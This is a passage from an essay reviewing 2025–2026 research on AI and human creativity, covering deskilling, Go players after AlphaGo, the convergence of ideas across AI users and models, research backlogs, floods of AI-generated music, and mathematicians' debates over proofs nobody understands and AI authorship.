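Creative work involves many failed attempts, so a tool that made people give up sooner could harm their creative work even if it didn't affect their imagination. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI, people who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Some may have done so because they were annoyed at losing the tool, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts or extends to writing a song.

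Evidence about established skills is thinner. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, includes a study of experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI before the doctors' clinics introduced it with 648 done without AI afterwards. Doctors found a growth of the relevant kind in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, and spotting growths is very different from composing music. But the result suggests that even experts can lose a skill they practise less.

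Brain recordings are harder to interpret. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT than in people who wrote alone. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which the ChatGPT users had to write without it. One would also expect any labour-saving tool to reduce effort, and the harm depends on whether people stop practising something they will need.

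Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, argues that using AI shifts people's mental effort among the skills that make up metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. Users get constant practice at predicting what the AI will do and steering it, because they see the result of each prompt immediately. They get much less practice at deciding beforehand what they want, exploring alternatives, judging whether a result is original and reflecting on what they have learned. A person could therefore become skilled at getting polished work from an AI without becoming better at recognising a new idea.

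Mikeda has not tested this framework, but parts of it fit the experimental results. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT did not make students better at picking out their own most creative idea. In Kumar and colleagues' first experiment, the AI's suggestions scored nearly half a point higher for originality on a five-point scale than the ideas people submitted after seeing them. People may have had good reasons to prefer their own ideas, but they may also have failed to see which were better.

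Deciding what to say before turning to the AI may matter too. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compares three ways of dividing story-writing between people and AI. As the AI did more of the creative work, the stories drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime.

Good habits seem to help people be creative with AI, though the evidence is weaker than some summaries suggest. In the consulting-firm trial, using ChatGPT gave more useful information and more chances to switch tasks or rest to employees who planned and monitored their own thinking well. Sun and colleagues link those benefits to creativity, but they account for only about a sixth of the difference in supervisors' ratings. These findings are narrower than MIT Sloan's claim that ChatGPT raised creativity only among those employees. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects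 of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes more generally that the effects depend on how much people use AI and on whether the tool makes them question its suggestions.

### What professional Go players learned

The best evidence that AI can make people lastingly more creative comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed in 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after the program's own preferred move:

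quality = 100 − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the player's move)

If the best move would have left a player with a 55 per cent chance of winning and her own move left her with 52 per cent, her move scores 97. The researchers measured novelty by how early each game first departed from all previous games in the records, with earlier departures counting as more novel.

The quality of professional play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before the programs, a novel move was on average about 0.6 points worse than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1, which narrowed the gap to about 0.1. These amounts are small for one move, but each player makes about 30 moves in the part of the game that the researchers studied.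 The players' choices became both newer and better, as the standard definition of creativity requires.

Professionals cannot consult a program during a game, so the improvement was in their own unaided play. Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They left out the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still improved. Moves also improved later in the game, when players almost always face a position that nobody has seen before, and in replies to opponents who had departed from the program's best line. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier records, human play after 2016 still looked more novel. Memorisation probably helped, but it cannot explain all of the improvement.

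The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, so it cannot prove that AI caused the change. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether novelty caused the better play. Still, any other explanation would have to account for the sudden improvement after decades of little change.

People learning Go have an advantage over writers because a program can immediately show them how much each possible move helps or hurts, and they can explore why. An AI can tell a novelist that one ending is better than another, but readers may disagree, and no final score settles the question. Design falls between the two, since an engineer can simulate whether a bridge will stand but not whether people will find it beautiful.

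Mathematics and programming are closer to Go than biology is, because a computer can check the result. But a proof checker such as Lean can only check whether each step is valid, while a Go program can grade any move. A mathematician could learn a great deal from an AI's proof if she could follow its main idea, but less from a proof of 17 million lines that nobody can yet explain. Biologists may have to wait months to find out whether an AI's suggestion was any good.

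Professional Go players also have a strong reason to learn because they must compete alone, whereas a writer can keep using AI until her book comes out. She could still train like a Go player by drafting a scene herself, comparing it with several AI alternatives, working out why one is better and then rewriting hers without help. Nobody has yet spent years following writers who work this way. The Go players were also highly trained before the programs arrived, so their progress is weak evidence that someone who has never written a story would learn as much.

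## Whether individual gains add up across a population

Even if AI helps most of its users make better work, the Renaissance case also depends on those gains adding up across the population. They may not if people who use the same tools end up making very similar things, because a culture gets less from a thousand good songs when they cover ten subjects instead of two hundred.

### How work can improve while its range shrinks

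In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, each person writes a story based on an idea picked at random from a list of 200. The ideas rate 5 out of 10 on average. Half of the writers then start asking an AI for ideas, and it offers them only ten of the 200, each rated 8. If a story is as good as its idea, the average story improves from 5 to 6.5, but 500 writers now share ten ideas.

The effective number of ideas measures this crowding. If *p* is the share of stories that use a particular idea, then:

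effective number = 1 / (sum of p² over all ideas)

The sum is the chance that two stories picked at random use the same idea. At first each idea has a share of 1/200, so the sum is 1/200 and the effective number is 200. Once half the writers use AI, each of its ten ideas has a share of 5.25 per cent and each of the other 190 has a share of 0.25 per cent:

1 / (10 × 0.0525² + 190 × 0.0025²) ≈ 35

By this measure, the stories are as varied as if everyone drew evenly on just 35 ideas.

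The number of distinct ideas changes little. When 1,000 people choose at random, about 199 of the 200 ideas appear at least once. After half of them switch to AI, about 184 still do. Entropy, another common measure, gives popular ideas less weight than squaring does, and its result falls between the other two.

| Measure | Nobody uses AI | Half use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that appear at least once | 199 | 184 |
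| Effective number, from entropy | 200 | 81 |
| Effective number, from squared shares | 200 | 35 |

Which measure to use depends on the purpose. A reader who picks stories at random will keep finding the popular ideas, so 35 is the best measure of her experience. A medical researcher may need only one person in the world to have a good idea, so 184 matters more to her.

The effective number can also fall when nothing has disappeared. Suppose the original 1,000 writers carry on without AI, and 1,000 first-time writers join them, all using the AI's ten ideas. The shares are the same as in the first example, so the effective number again falls from 200 to 35, even though every old story still exists and there are 1,000 new ones rated 8. A finding that AI lowers diversity is therefore much more worrying if AI-assisted work replaces other work than if it adds to it.

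### Why people who share a model converge

A language model gives some answers a much higher probability than others, so when thousands of people ask it similar questions, most of them get one of its most likely answers. People who come up with ideas on their own start from different memories and interests. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which each person's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with another creativity tool, but the ideas of the whole group were more alike with ChatGPT. Users could not have noticed this by looking only at their own ideas.

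Doshi and Hauser found this convergence in their story-writing experiment, where stories by writers who could see GPT-4's ideas were more similar to one another than stories by writers without AI. In a later brainstorming study that Youngblood and colleagues cite, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique among people working without AI, while 94 per cent of the ideas from people using ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

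Something similar may be happening in web design. In "vibe coding", a person describes the software she wants and an AI builds it. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) examined 73 websites that graduate students built this way for as many different businesses, including taco trucks, a barber and a school in India. The students' instructor had recommended one tool, Lovable, and the marking scheme rewarded original designs that avoided a generic AI look. The sites had about as much variety as twelve, eight or six distinct designs, depending on the measure.

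The figure of twelve is calculated directly from the pages' visual similarity, as measured by an image-recognition model. The other two figures require sorting the sites into groups first, and reasonable ways of sorting them produced between three and twelve groups. The study also has no comparison with websites that people built without AI, so it is unknown how much of the striking similarity among the 73 sites was due to AI. Small-business sites often look alike anyway, and earlier research found that web design had been converging since about 2007, partly because designers shared templates and code.

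The students do not seem to have noticed. Among the 58 who answered a survey, those who felt more in control of the design did not make detectably more distinctive sites. Nine students recorded themselves at work, and only 3.4 per cent of their 440 spoken judgements about the results concerned originality. They could judge whether a page looked good, but not whether it resembled the other 72, which they could not see.

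### Whether rival models give different answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that competition between AI companies would not stop people from converging on similar ideas, because different models also give similar answers. In one test, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

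In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers, but weavers in only 13.6 per cent, behind sculptors and pickpockets. There were also many rarer comparisons. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it made the models look more uniform than most topics would have.

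Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how Jiang and colleagues decided that answers were suspiciously similar. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to one question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to have less in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs still passed the original similarity threshold. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed it two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

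This criticism corrects the description of the problem but does little to show that the problem isn't real. If four-fifths of the answers from three competing companies use the same metaphor, they are more concentrated than they would be in two equal clusters. But neither team asked people for a metaphor about time, and many would probably have said "river" too.

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, provide a human comparison for other tasks. They had three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write short stories, invent slogans for a smartphone and list unusual uses for objects. They then compared the results with what people had produced for the same tasks:

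diversity ratio = (1 − average similarity of AI answers) / (1 − average similarity of human answers)

A ratio of 1 means the AI's answers vary as much as people's. All nine combinations of model and task fell below 1, and GPT-5.4's slogans scored only 0.18. The size of the gap again depended heavily on the measure. Claude's answers on the unusual-uses task scored 0.31 when a computer compared their meanings, but 0.72 when Azad and Baten counted how often two answers named the same underlying use.

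Azad and Baten also estimate what this similarity costs a person who wants her work to stand out. Let Δ be the average similarity of the AI's answers minus that of people's answers, and *X* the number of other people using the same model for the same task. They assume that the user loses this share of the value of being distinctive:

share lost = 1 − e^(−XΔ)

For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ is 0.331. She would lose 28 per cent of the value if one other person used the model, and 96 per cent if ten others did. These losses are probably too high, because the formula treats extra similarity as the chance that two slogans clash, and slogans can be fairly similar without reducing each other's value. But the formula shows why the problem might partly correct itself, because each user has more to gain from doing something else as more people use the model.

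### What happens as more people use AI

Most experiments compare a group in which nobody uses AI with one in which everybody does. Real populations are usually somewhere in between, and diversity need not fall steadily as more people adopt AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, show why with a simple formula. Let *x* be the share of people who use AI. If someone picks two works at random, both come from people without AI with probability (1 − x)², both come from AI users with probability x², and there is one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). The average difference between two works is therefore:

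diversity = (1 − x)²·H + x²·A + 2x(1 − x)·B

Here *H* is the average difference between two works made without AI, *A* is the average difference between two made with it, and *B* is the average difference between one of each.

Suppose *H* is 0.5, *A* is 0.2 and *B* is 0.6, so AI-assisted works resemble one another but differ from what people make alone. Diversity is 0.50 when nobody uses AI, rises to 0.52 when a fifth of people do, and falls to 0.20 when everyone does. A few AI-assisted works add variety because they differ from unassisted ones, but when many people use AI, the similarity among their works reduces diversity.

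To measure these quantities, Nguyen and colleagues used eight tasks and several ways of dividing the labour, and collected 50 works for each combination. Four tasks asked for a very short story and four for a scientific hypothesis. One hypothesis task asked why stars might be disappearing one by one from the night sky. People working alone suggested that a huge cloud was passing, that aliens were draining the stars' energy, or that the world was an illusion and its artist was erasing them. The AI suggested a drifting sheet of dark matter, then a living sheet of dark matter, then a living wave of it.

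As the share of AI users grew, average quality generally rose and diversity generally fell. Diversity fell most when people copied the AI's answer unchanged, and less when a person edited the AI's draft or the AI edited a person's draft. Nobody in the study chose whether to adopt AI. Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing works from the different groups in different proportions, so the results don't reflect how people might respond to one another.

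### Science as a whole

Scientists have used AI for decades, so researchers can look for these effects outside the laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. The team trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

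Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Some of this difference must reflect who takes up AI, since ambitious and well-funded scientists may adopt it first. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but this cannot remove every difference between users and non-users.

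To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how wide an area random batches of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of about 200 sub-fields. AI papers also led to 22 per cent less engagement among the scientists who followed up on them, a pattern that the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes as "lonely crowds" around popular topics.

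The figure of 4.63 per cent compares AI papers with other papers in batches of the same size, so it does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Scientists who use AI also publish more, and three batches of slightly narrower papers may well cover more topics than one batch of broader ones. Adding AI papers to the literature cannot by itself reduce the range of topics it covers. That range would shrink only if scientists abandoned other topics to do AI-assisted work.

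AI could draw scientists away from fields with little data. Hao and colleagues find that AI research is concentrated in areas with plentiful data, and that a topic's popularity and funding explain little of this pattern. If AI makes careers in data-rich fields much more rewarding, young scientists have a reason to leave other fields. But most of the evidence concerns older kinds of AI, which need large datasets in a way that a chatbot does not. The researchers call their results for generative AI preliminary.

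*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI score higher on two measures of novelty and receive more citations, especially when researchers adapt AI to their field instead of using it as a ready-made tool. This result and the findings above can both be true, because each AI paper may depart further from earlier work while AI papers as a group resemble one another more.

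### Who has the ideas and who writes them down

The remedy researchers have tested most is to change what people do themselves and what they leave to AI. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Mengchen Dong and Hiromu Yakura asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through the most boring class of their lives. Some worked alone. Some first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, each with an explanation. Others wrote their own metaphor, and the AI then suggested ways to explain it.

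The metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied the ideas. When people supplied the ideas and the AI only helped with the explanation, the metaphors were about as varied as those of people without AI.

About half of the writers were not native English speakers, and they had 34 first languages between them. Without AI, their metaphors were more varied than those of native speakers and similar in quality. They remained more varied when AI helped only with explanations, but when AI supplied the ideas, the difference was too small to detect. The direct test of whether AI had reduced the difference was inconclusive, so the apparent drop may be due to chance. Metaphors were most varied among people who chose to work with the AI in their own language and translate at the end. This is a promising and simple remedy, but people who make this choice may differ from those who do not.

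Nguyen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their experiment, diversity was best preserved when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final version. Hypotheses written this way were more varied than those of people working alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. When the roles were reversed, the results were more alike.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers compared. A metaphor consists almost entirely of its idea, so a writer who accepts the AI's suggestion has little left to add. Dong and Yakura's main comparison also left out the explanations. When they included the explanations, responses from people who had used AI only for that part also became more alike, by at least as much as responses from people who had taken its ideas. Nguyen and colleagues compared complete answers, in which wording matters too. The experiments suggest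 that AI reduces variety in whichever part of the work people hand over to it, so a population that wants varied ideas or varied prose would need to produce that part itself.

The story-writing experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories that began from the same prompt. Stories by chains of people scored 0.53, and stories by chains of AI agents scored 0.19. Adding one person to an AI chain raised the diversity of the final stories to 0.40 if the person revised the story, 0.36 if they planned it and 0.28 if they wrote the first draft. A person who only reviewed the AI's drafts made almost no difference, with a score of 0.21.

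Li and colleagues recommend having people do the planning because it added variety while the stories stayed about as creative as those written by AI alone. A human plan seems to survive revision because AI revisers mostly reword and elaborate what they receive, while people more often cut or change parts of the plot. Without a human plan, two separate AI chains both produced stories about a researcher for whom a conscious machine made up for the loss of his daughter. The agents all used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, so newer models may need less human help.

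People may not choose the methods that keep culture varied. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, writers who used AI-supplied metaphors got higher ratings for aptness and explanation, though the most original work gained little. Non-native speakers gained almost nothing from the method that kept ideas varied. So each writer had a reason to use the AI's ideas, even though the collection became less varied when everyone did.

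### Making the models more varied

Changing the models might be easier than changing people's habits. Telling each model to answer as people with different personalities, as Azad and Baten did, made the answers more varied in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Claude's slogans rose from 0.67 to 0.96 on the diversity ratio, close enough to 1 that the remaining gap could be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, whereas Jiang and colleagues had concluded that lasting solutions would require companies to change how they train models.

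Nguyen and colleagues tested a system that picked at random from five models and a large set of personas. In most arrangements, people who worked with it produced more varied work than people who worked with a single model. Because the models and personas changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

These methods have not yet matched human variety in every task. Dong and Yakura gave three models the age, education, first language and other details of each of their 644 writers and asked for the same metaphors. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including people who had taken ideas from AI. The best model reached about 75 per cent of the diversity of people working alone. Making the models choose words more randomly helped up to a point. At the most extreme setting, one model became more varied, but about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

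Other proposed remedies address a plausible cause of the problem, but nobody has shown that they work. Boussioux and colleagues suggest that a website builder could show its users how many similar designs it has recently produced, or start by offering several very different ones. The University of Chicago's summary of the work by Hao and colleagues proposes rewarding research in areas with little data.

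### Groups that learn from one another

In most of these experiments, each person works alone and the researchers pool the results afterwards. But artists and scientists copy, reject and build on one another's work. Youngblood and colleagues argue that the results are more hopeful when experiments include this exchange.

A study by Shiiku and colleagues had people and AI agents repeatedly choose and rewrite their neighbours' stories. Networks containing only AI began with the most varied stories, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found, but mixed networks of people and AI overtook them over successive rounds. The AI agents kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and plots, and the combination sustained more variety than AI alone.

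In a search task, groups that alternated between people and AI also found better solutions than all-human or all-AI groups. AI agents working without people settled on a single strategy in 99 per cent of rounds, whereas people explored more widely. The mixed groups kept more variety than the AI groups, but Youngblood and colleagues do not report that they kept more than the human groups.

AI can also give a population an idea that people would almost never find on their own. In another experiment, only about one person in 600 discovered a counterintuitive strategy alone. When researchers placed three AI agents that knew the strategy in the first generation of players, it spread and survived through four later generations made up only of people. So many people could adopt a strategy like this that the effective number of strategies falls, yet the population would still be better off. Variety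 is valuable mainly because it helps people find good ideas, and it often makes sense to copy a good idea once someone has found it.

What a group invents also depends on how its members are connected. When everyone can see everyone else's work, the group quickly agrees on one solution, which is useful for easy problems. Groups with only partial connections keep trying several approaches for longer and can reach complex inventions that fully connected groups miss. A model that hundreds of millions of people consult connects them much more closely than before.

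### From a few minutes to several decades

The experiments give good evidence that people produce more similar work when they put the same question to the same model and accept its suggestions, but much weaker evidence about what a civilisation will make over the next thirty years. Giving everyone the same task makes results easy to compare, but it probably exaggerates how similar people's work would be in ordinary life, where one person might ask for a song about a grandfather's fishing boat and another for a game about tax inspectors. Experiments also rarely last long enough for people to tire of a style and turn against it, as audiences and artists often have.

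Over decades, other effects could make homogenisation worse. If companies train new models on text and images that older models produced, the range of answers may narrow with each generation of models. People who grow up with AI might also have fewer ideas of their own to bring to it, which a twenty-minute experiment on adults cannot test.

The number of creators may also change. Boussioux and colleagues describe research on an online art platform where the average AI-assisted picture was less novel than before. But artists who used AI made so many more pictures that they still contributed more novel work in total. Reimers and Waldfogel found a similar pattern for the value of books. In both cases, a larger supply made up for a lower average, at least for people who can find the good work.

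Go provides the longest record. AI helped professionals play better and depart from familiar sequences sooner, but Youngblood and colleagues cite an analysis of four centuries of games, which found that superhuman programs disrupted openings only modestly and briefly. The variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before those programs existed, as many small circles of players merged into a few large ones. A researcher who compared only the 1980s with the 2020s might have blamed AI for the whole decline.

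## Whether far more new work can be checked, found and understood

A flood of new books or pictures helps readers and viewers only if someone can pick out the good ones. In science, someone also has to find out which new ideas are true. The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of this problem long before generative AI. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to plant breeding. Inventors combine old ideas, much as breeders cross existing varieties, and each success can go into further crosses. With *n* ideas, the number of possible pairs is:

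n(n − 1)/2

A hundred ideas can be combined into 4,950 pairs, and a thousand into 499,500. Scientists who can test 1,000 pairs a year would need about five years to test the first set and about 500 to test the second.

Suppose one test in a hundred produces a usable new idea, so scientists gain ten a year. Adding ten ideas to a hundred creates 1,045 new pairs, so the backlog hardly grows. Adding ten to a thousand creates 10,045 new pairs, about ten times as many as scientists can test in a year. At that point, an AI that only suggested more combinations would not increase the number of usable ideas per year. An AI that doubled the speed of testing, or picked pairs that were twice as likely to work, would raise it from ten to 20. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth depends less on generating ideas than on processing them into usable form.

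The number of untested pairs exaggerates the loss, however. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, studies what happens when people search through ever more combinations for the best one. Suppose the values of ideas follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that very good ideas are rare and even better ones are much rarer. The best of *N* ideas then has an expected value of roughly:

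ln N + 0.58

That is 9.1 for 4,950 pairs and 13.7 for 499,500. Someone who tested a random 1% of the 499,500 pairs would still expect to find an idea about two-thirds as good as the best. Missing most of the pairs would be a far greater loss in a field where a few ideas are worth more than all the rest combined.

### Backlogs in science

Many scientists say their backlogs of untested hypotheses are growing. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues report a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.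 Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's staff, treats validation as the biggest question for science policy.

These are the scientists' own impressions, and they cannot show that AI caused the backlogs. A longer list of hypotheses can also be an advantage. A biologist who has 40 ideas and tests the best five should do better than one who has five and tests them all, as long as the first can tell which of her 40 are best.

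STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members. If each paper needs three reviews, the average member has to write or commission about 50 reviews, up from 24 with 800 papers. Submissions to ICLR, a much larger machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then 60,000 in two years.

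The committee says AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them, so it limited authors to five submissions each and made the papers and their authors' names public. Authors must also send a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but the committee expects them to disclose it.

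Submissions doubled despite these rules, though there might have been more without them. The total doesn't show how many papers relied heavily on AI or how many are good, and the committee will not announce its decisions until February 2027. The 1,665 papers may well include more good ones than the earlier 800 did.

Limits on submissions can also shut out the people whom supporters of the Renaissance case hope to bring in. ICLR allows 20 papers from an established author but only one from someone who has never published at a major conference in the field. Reviewers have to protect their time somehow, and a track record is easy to check, but a gifted teenager with a laptop and an AI pipeline doesn't have one.

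### Songs that hardly anyone hears

Music streaming services accept far more music than anyone could listen to. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. At three minutes each, one day's tracks would take about six months to play without a break. Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, typically because bots played the songs to collect royalties. If 85 per cent are still fraudulent, people listening to AI music account for less than half a per cent of all streams.

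This is weaker evidence against AI music than it looks. Deezer keeps the tracks out of its recommendations, so listeners rarely come across them by chance. The figures also compare new uploads with all listening, much of which goes to songs that are years old. It would be fairer to compare AI tracks with songs that unknown musicians uploaded on the same day, most of which probably have very few listeners too.

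Long before generative AI, people were producing more work than audiences had attention for. In *Dialing for Videos* (2023), Ryan McGrady and colleagues drew a random sample of YouTube videos and found that fewer than 4 per cent had more than 10,000 views, but that these received about 94 per cent of all the views. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data on books, too, the number of new releases grew far faster than the value to readers.

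A work can be creative even if almost nobody sees it. Someone who makes a song for her father's birthday may have the audience she wanted, so low streaming figures are weak evidence about whether AI helps individuals create. They matter more for the claim that individual gains add up across a population, because a good song that nobody else finds adds nothing to other people's lives. The number of uploads is also a poor measure of how many people are creative, since one person may upload thousands of generated tracks just to collect royalties.

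Suppose people make a million songs a year, of which 1 per cent are good, and AI adds ten million, of which 0.2 per cent are good. The number of good songs triples, from 10,000 to 30,000. But a listener who picks at random now has to hear about 370 songs on average to find a good one, instead of 100. Whether she is better off depends on how well somebody sorts the songs for her.

Popularity helps people find good work, but unreliably. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. They split some of the listeners into eight groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The hits differed from group to group. The best songs, as judged by people who could not see the download counts, rarely did badly and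 the worst rarely did well, but how the rest did depended largely on luck.

Editors can sort submissions more carefully, but they have limited time. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions after it received about 500 machine-written stories alongside about 700 by people. The magazine did not want to publish the machine-written stories, but they still made it harder for human writers to reach an editor.

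### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematics has a better filter, because a computer can confirm a proof that nobody has read. Mathematicians disagree about how much such a proof is worth. On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Terence Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem usually produced a new method, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that companies are racing to produce answers and leaving no time for this work or for crediting earlier mathematicians.

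Tao had described the problem in more detail in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). After someone finds a proof, others have to verify it, explain it clearly, use it in their own work and eventually rebuild it as part of the standard theory. AI is speeding up the discovery and checking of proofs more than the later stages, so Tao expects unread and half-understood results to pile up. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. Solving problems used to be a good sign of progress at every stage, because people rarely solved a hard problem without learning something that others could use. It becomes a worse sign when a machine can solve a problem without improving anyone's understanding of it.

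Other mathematicians object to putting understanding first. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, explains that some mathematicians, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, doesn't want to tell them their temperament is wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), pointing out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. But each part of that proof had a human author who could answer questions about it, which may not be true of a machine's proof.

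Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has a better reply, partly because he shares many of the medallists' worries. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a machine that answers every important question and writes beautiful explanations. People would still have to learn what it had found, so he expects that mathematicians who want to understand will be needed more than ever. He thinks the danger comes from universities and journals that reward people for proving theorems, which no longer requires much understanding.

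In a talk a month earlier, *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Litt described how progress could stall if those rewards stay the same. Mathematicians would ask AI to choose conjectures and prove them, then publish several short papers a day that they had not read themselves. He was not predicting this, but he pointed to some early signs. Three groups had produced very similar proofs of the same conjecture at almost the same time. Several colleagues had told him that they no longer discuss unfinished work, because someone with a good model could complete it first.

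If Litt is right, changing what universities reward would protect understanding more than asking companies to leave famous problems alone. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, likewise argues in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) for preserving people's ability to explore mathematics rather than a stock of unsolved problems.

A solved problem can still teach someone a great deal. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He did not know that Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier. He wrote down the differences between successive powers, then the differences between those, and noticed that they eventually become constant. For cubes it looks like this:

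1, 8, 27, 64, 125
7, 19, 37, 61
12, 18, 24
6, 6

He never proved the theorem, but he later understood the topic much better because he had discovered the pattern himself. He had never heard of Euler's proof, so it did not discourage him. A child today will know that an AI can answer almost any question she might try, so she may not bother. Litt's reforms would help professionals more than they would help a child like her.

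### Whose name goes on the paper

Mathematicians are also arguing over who should be named as the author of work done by AI. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves credit and responsibility for people. One of its drafters recalls in Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that it grew out of a 2025 workshop of 60 mathematicians, computer scientists and others. STOC's call for papers also requires every author to be human. By contrast, OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

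Readers normally learn from an author's name who had the ideas and who is responsible for mistakes. When AI contributes ideas, these may no longer be the same person. Listing Claude as an author shows more accurately where an idea came from, but Claude cannot take responsibility for an error the way a professor can. A company can take responsibility, but a puzzled reader wouldn't know from its name whom to ask.

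Listing only people as authors settles who is responsible for a paper, but it may give them credit for a machine's ideas. It would also distort measurements of whether AI makes people more creative, because mathematicians' publication records would improve even if their own ideas did not. The simplest remedy is to keep human authors and require a clear statement of what the AI did. The Leiden Declaration calls for such a section, and STOC suggests a paragraph on "AI methodology" in every paper.

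Tao proposes a stricter test, similar to STOC's video rule, under which authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. The Riemann proof currently fails this test. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge published only four pages of text alongside the code. Tao's rule makes sense for deciding what a journal should print or whom a university should hire. But other mathematicians can already rely on the theorem in their own work, so it would be odd to deny that the proof has added to knowledge.

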